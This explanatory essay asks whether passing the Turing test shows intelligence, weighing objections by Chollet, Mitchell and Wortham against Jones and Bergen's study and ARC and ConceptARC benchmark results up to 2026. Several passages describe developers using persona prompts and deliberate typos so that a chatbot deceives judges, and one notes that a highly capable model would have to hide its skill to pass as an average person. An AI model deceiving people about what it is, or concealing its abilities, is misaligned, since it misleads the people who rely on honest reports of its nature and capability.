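Models can now pass for human in short typed conversations, but whether that takes intelligence is a separate question. According to the summary line of *ChatGPT broke the Turing test*, LLMs mimic human chatter, but scientists disagree about their ability to reason. Chollet, Mitchell and Wortham each gave Biever grounds for doubting that such mimicry is much evidence of intelligence.

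### A thought experiment without a rubric

Chollet saw Turing's proposal as a thought experiment, and Mitchell pointed out that it gave few details. She also told Communications of the ACM that people had taken the idea "too literally". The argument is that a score means something only if testers agree on the procedure, because without a rubric, two experiments can both be called Turing tests and reach opposite results.

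Jones and Bergen (2025) acknowledge in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that Turing did not say whether judges should be laypeople or experts, how much the players should know about one another, or what should motivate them. They made these choices themselves and registered their hypotheses in advance. The objection that Turing left the test underspecified therefore limits what anyone can say about "the" Turing test, but a well-specified experiment can still be informative. Whatever Turing intended, later researchers can turn his thought experiment into a measurement, though they still have to show what it measures.

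### Deceiving the jury

Chollet also objected to the aim of the game. "It's all about trying to deceive the jury," he said. Only the judge's verdict counts, so developers who want to pass have a reason to work on tricks that sway the judge but have nothing to do with useful abilities. Past tests support his objection: Eugene Goostman's programmers presented the chatbot as a 13-year-old, AI21 Labs added deliberate spelling mistakes, and a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more capable.

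Jones and Bergen defend the Turing test by comparing it with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers normally use. A model may have seen similar questions in training or found a shortcut to the answers. The Turing test is interactive and adversarial because a judge can ask anything and press on a weak reply. But this advantage depends on what judges ask, and few asked about knowledge or reasoning.

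They also argue that tricks alone cannot win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. That is partly right. The very small LLM that Rahimov and colleagues tested also had a persona prompt, yet it fooled few people who could compare it with a human. But real people are not always hard to beat, because they don't know what a judge expects a human to sound like. Judges most often cited writing style, so slang could decide a game between two fluent witnesses.

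Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They also value it for showing whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which matters for fraud and misinformation. Chollet can accept this use because he objected to deception as a goal for computer science, not to measuring its dangers.

### Reading human thinking into machines

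Wortham warned of a "curse of anthropomorphization". He said people can make sense of goal-directed behaviour only by using human models, so they imagine that a machine is "thinking like us, under the covers". He meant this as general advice for understanding AI, but it also suggests that passing the Turing test may be stronger evidence of the judges' tendency to see human thought in a machine than of the machine's intelligence.

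ELIZA is the usual example of the bias Wortham described, since people credited a simple program with human qualities. Jones and Bergen see partial confirmation in how often their own judges chose ELIZA as the human. But the judges who chose it for its sarcasm had misjudged how machines behave, which is a different mistake from seeing a mind in everything. A three-party test also leaves less room for Wortham's bias, because the judge must decide that one witness is a machine. His warning applies better to people who hear that a model has passed and conclude that it thinks as they do.

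### Inferring general ability from one skill

Mitchell's main argument was about exams such as the US bar exam, on which OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of people. Good results across many exams are reliable evidence of wider ability in a person, because human abilities tend to go together. LLMs work very differently, so she warned that the same inference "won't always work for AI systems". When she slightly reworded a question from a business exam that ChatGPT had passed, ChatGPT got it wrong, although anyone who could answer the original could answer the new version. Nick Ryder, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that equal scores do not make a model and a person equivalent.

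Extending Mitchell's argument to the Turing test is a natural inference, though she was not talking about conversation. People assume that a fluent conversation partner can do many other things because fluent humans usually can. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, came close to saying this in the feature when he said LLMs showed that "you can have very fluent language without genuine understanding".

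Turing had answered a related objection in 1950, that nobody could know whether a machine thinks without being that machine. He replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that other people think either. In practice we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks" and go by what people say and do. Jones and Bergen conclude that if judges cannot tell a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

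How far this argument applies depends on how much behaviour the judge sees. According to The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, the underlying logic is that humans are intelligent, so anything that imitates them effectively is likely to be intelligent too. Turing imagined questions on almost any field of human endeavour, but a modern judge has five minutes and mostly makes small talk. If we judge people by everything we have seen them do, it is only fair to count what a machine does outside the chat as well.

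### The puzzles GPT-4 failed

Biever's main evidence beyond chatbot conversations was a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet told Biever that the puzzles test the ability to adapt to things one has not seen before. He considers that ability the essence of intelligence, so by his definition, whether a machine sounds human is irrelevant.

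Mitchell's team made an easier version of ARC, called ConceptARC. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, a grey line splits each grid into two halves, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left one if they differ. Another puzzle in the group asks the solver to keep only objects of the same shape. This variety makes it harder to solve a whole group without understanding the concept.

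The 415 people in the study averaged 91%, while GPT-4 averaged 19%. GPT-4 scored 33% on puzzles about finding the centre and under 30% in every other category, with a low of 3%. People and GPT-4 both had three tries at each grid.

Sam Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, thought the comparison was skewed against GPT-4. The public version accepted only text, so it received each grid as an array of numbers while people saw a picture. He said that even a model that was very good at this kind of reasoning might have failed. Mitchell conceded that the comparison might not be totally fair, but doubted that a version that accepted images would do much better. Bowman also believed that LLMs already had a basic, "spotty" capacity for abstract reasoning that improved as they grew.

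### What newer models can do

Two years later, Mitchell's team tested three "reasoning" models, LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the team gave each model all 480 ConceptARC grids, both as numbers and as images. The table shows each model's best score in each format, with one try per grid. People scored 73% with one try and 91% with three.

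| Solver | Grids as numbers | Grids as images |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 77% | 29% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 7% |

Bowman was right that LLMs would improve, but the number format does not look like their main handicap. These models did far better with numbers than with images, which fits Mitchell's doubts about image input. Even o3 reached 29% on images only when it could write and run code to analyse them. Without code, it scored no more than 7%.

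Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule in words. When the puzzles were presented as numbers, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

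The comparison with people is imperfect because they saw pictures, so they could not have used the colour numbers, and because about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Accuracy overstated the models' ability to find the intended ideas when they had numbers, but understated it when they had images. With images, o3 described the intended rule for 40% of the grids but produced only 29% of them correctly, which supports Bowman's general point that a low score can hide an ability.

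AI models can solve some of a puzzle's test grids and fail others. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 puzzles on the same 16 concepts as the original ConceptARC, each with ten test grids. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Some models may have been trained on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, though the new ones may also be harder. These were not the strongest models of 2026, so the figures don't show the limit of what AI can do.

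Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and layouts differed. This is evidence that the models form some shared abstractions, although the study did not show that the models use these abstractions to find answers.

The strongest systems can now solve most of the puzzles in the original ARC tests. In 2020, the winner of Chollet's contest solved 21% of the hidden puzzles. Beger and colleagues recount that a pre-release version of o3 later reached 88% on a different hidden set from the same series. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. On a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the best contest score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

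General-purpose models have caught up too, not just contest entries, which may owe their scores to methods built for these puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds in which a player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The set-up made a large difference to the score, as persona prompts did in the Turing test. The model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning.

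The best models still sometimes fail simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The set includes only questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Mitchell's reworded exam question was an informal test of the same kind. The best models now usually answer correctly after such changes, but less reliably than their single-try scores suggest.

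Most of the remaining mistakes involve vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study. On the harder images in *HumanSightBench* (2026), models' counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

### Imitation without ability, and ability without imitation

A system can often pass for human while failing simple puzzles. GPT-4 fooled about half its judges in two-party games, though judges identified real people as human more often, and it failed most of the ConceptARC puzzles.

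GPT-4o shows that a capable model can also fail to pass as human. When it was prompted to write informally and make mistakes, people who read its transcripts usually judged it human. Without a persona, in live three-party games, it did no better than the much simpler ELIZA. The two tests had different formats, but ability can't explain why GPT-4o and ELIZA scored alike, and GPT-4o failed because it didn't act like a person.

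Turing had anticipated this second case. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that if a machine could play the imitation game well, the objection need not trouble anyone. He treated passing as good evidence of thinking without treating failure as evidence against it. A capable model that fails is therefore consistent with his view, but a model that passes and cannot solve simple puzzles is a problem for it.

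A defender of Turing could reply that a good interrogator would have caught GPT-4 by giving it the puzzles typed out as numbers. But anyone who defends the thought experiment this way has to give up the claim that five minutes with a casual judge are enough.

Such counterexamples are now harder to find. A judge who typed out ConceptARC grids in 2025 would have found o3 about as accurate as people, and the remaining weaknesses are mostly visual, which a typed conversation can hardly test. Chollet's method of exposing an LLM by varying a familiar scenario and waiting for the stock answer relied partly on weaknesses that have since shrunk. High ability is now more likely to give a model away, because one that solved unfamiliar games as efficiently as GPT-6 Astra would have to hide its skill to seem like an average person.

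The case that LLMs cannot reason abstractly relied heavily on GPT-4's scores, and newer results have made it out of date. Chollet's objection to deception never depended on those scores, and it still applies because persona prompts change the verdict without changing the model's abilities. Wortham's warning is about human habits, so it applies to better models too, and more fluent ones may make it more pressing. Mitchell's objection still applies, but more narrowly. Strong models now have many of the abilities that people would expect from their conversation, but someone still has to test each one separately, including whether the model can repeat its success on a slightly different question.
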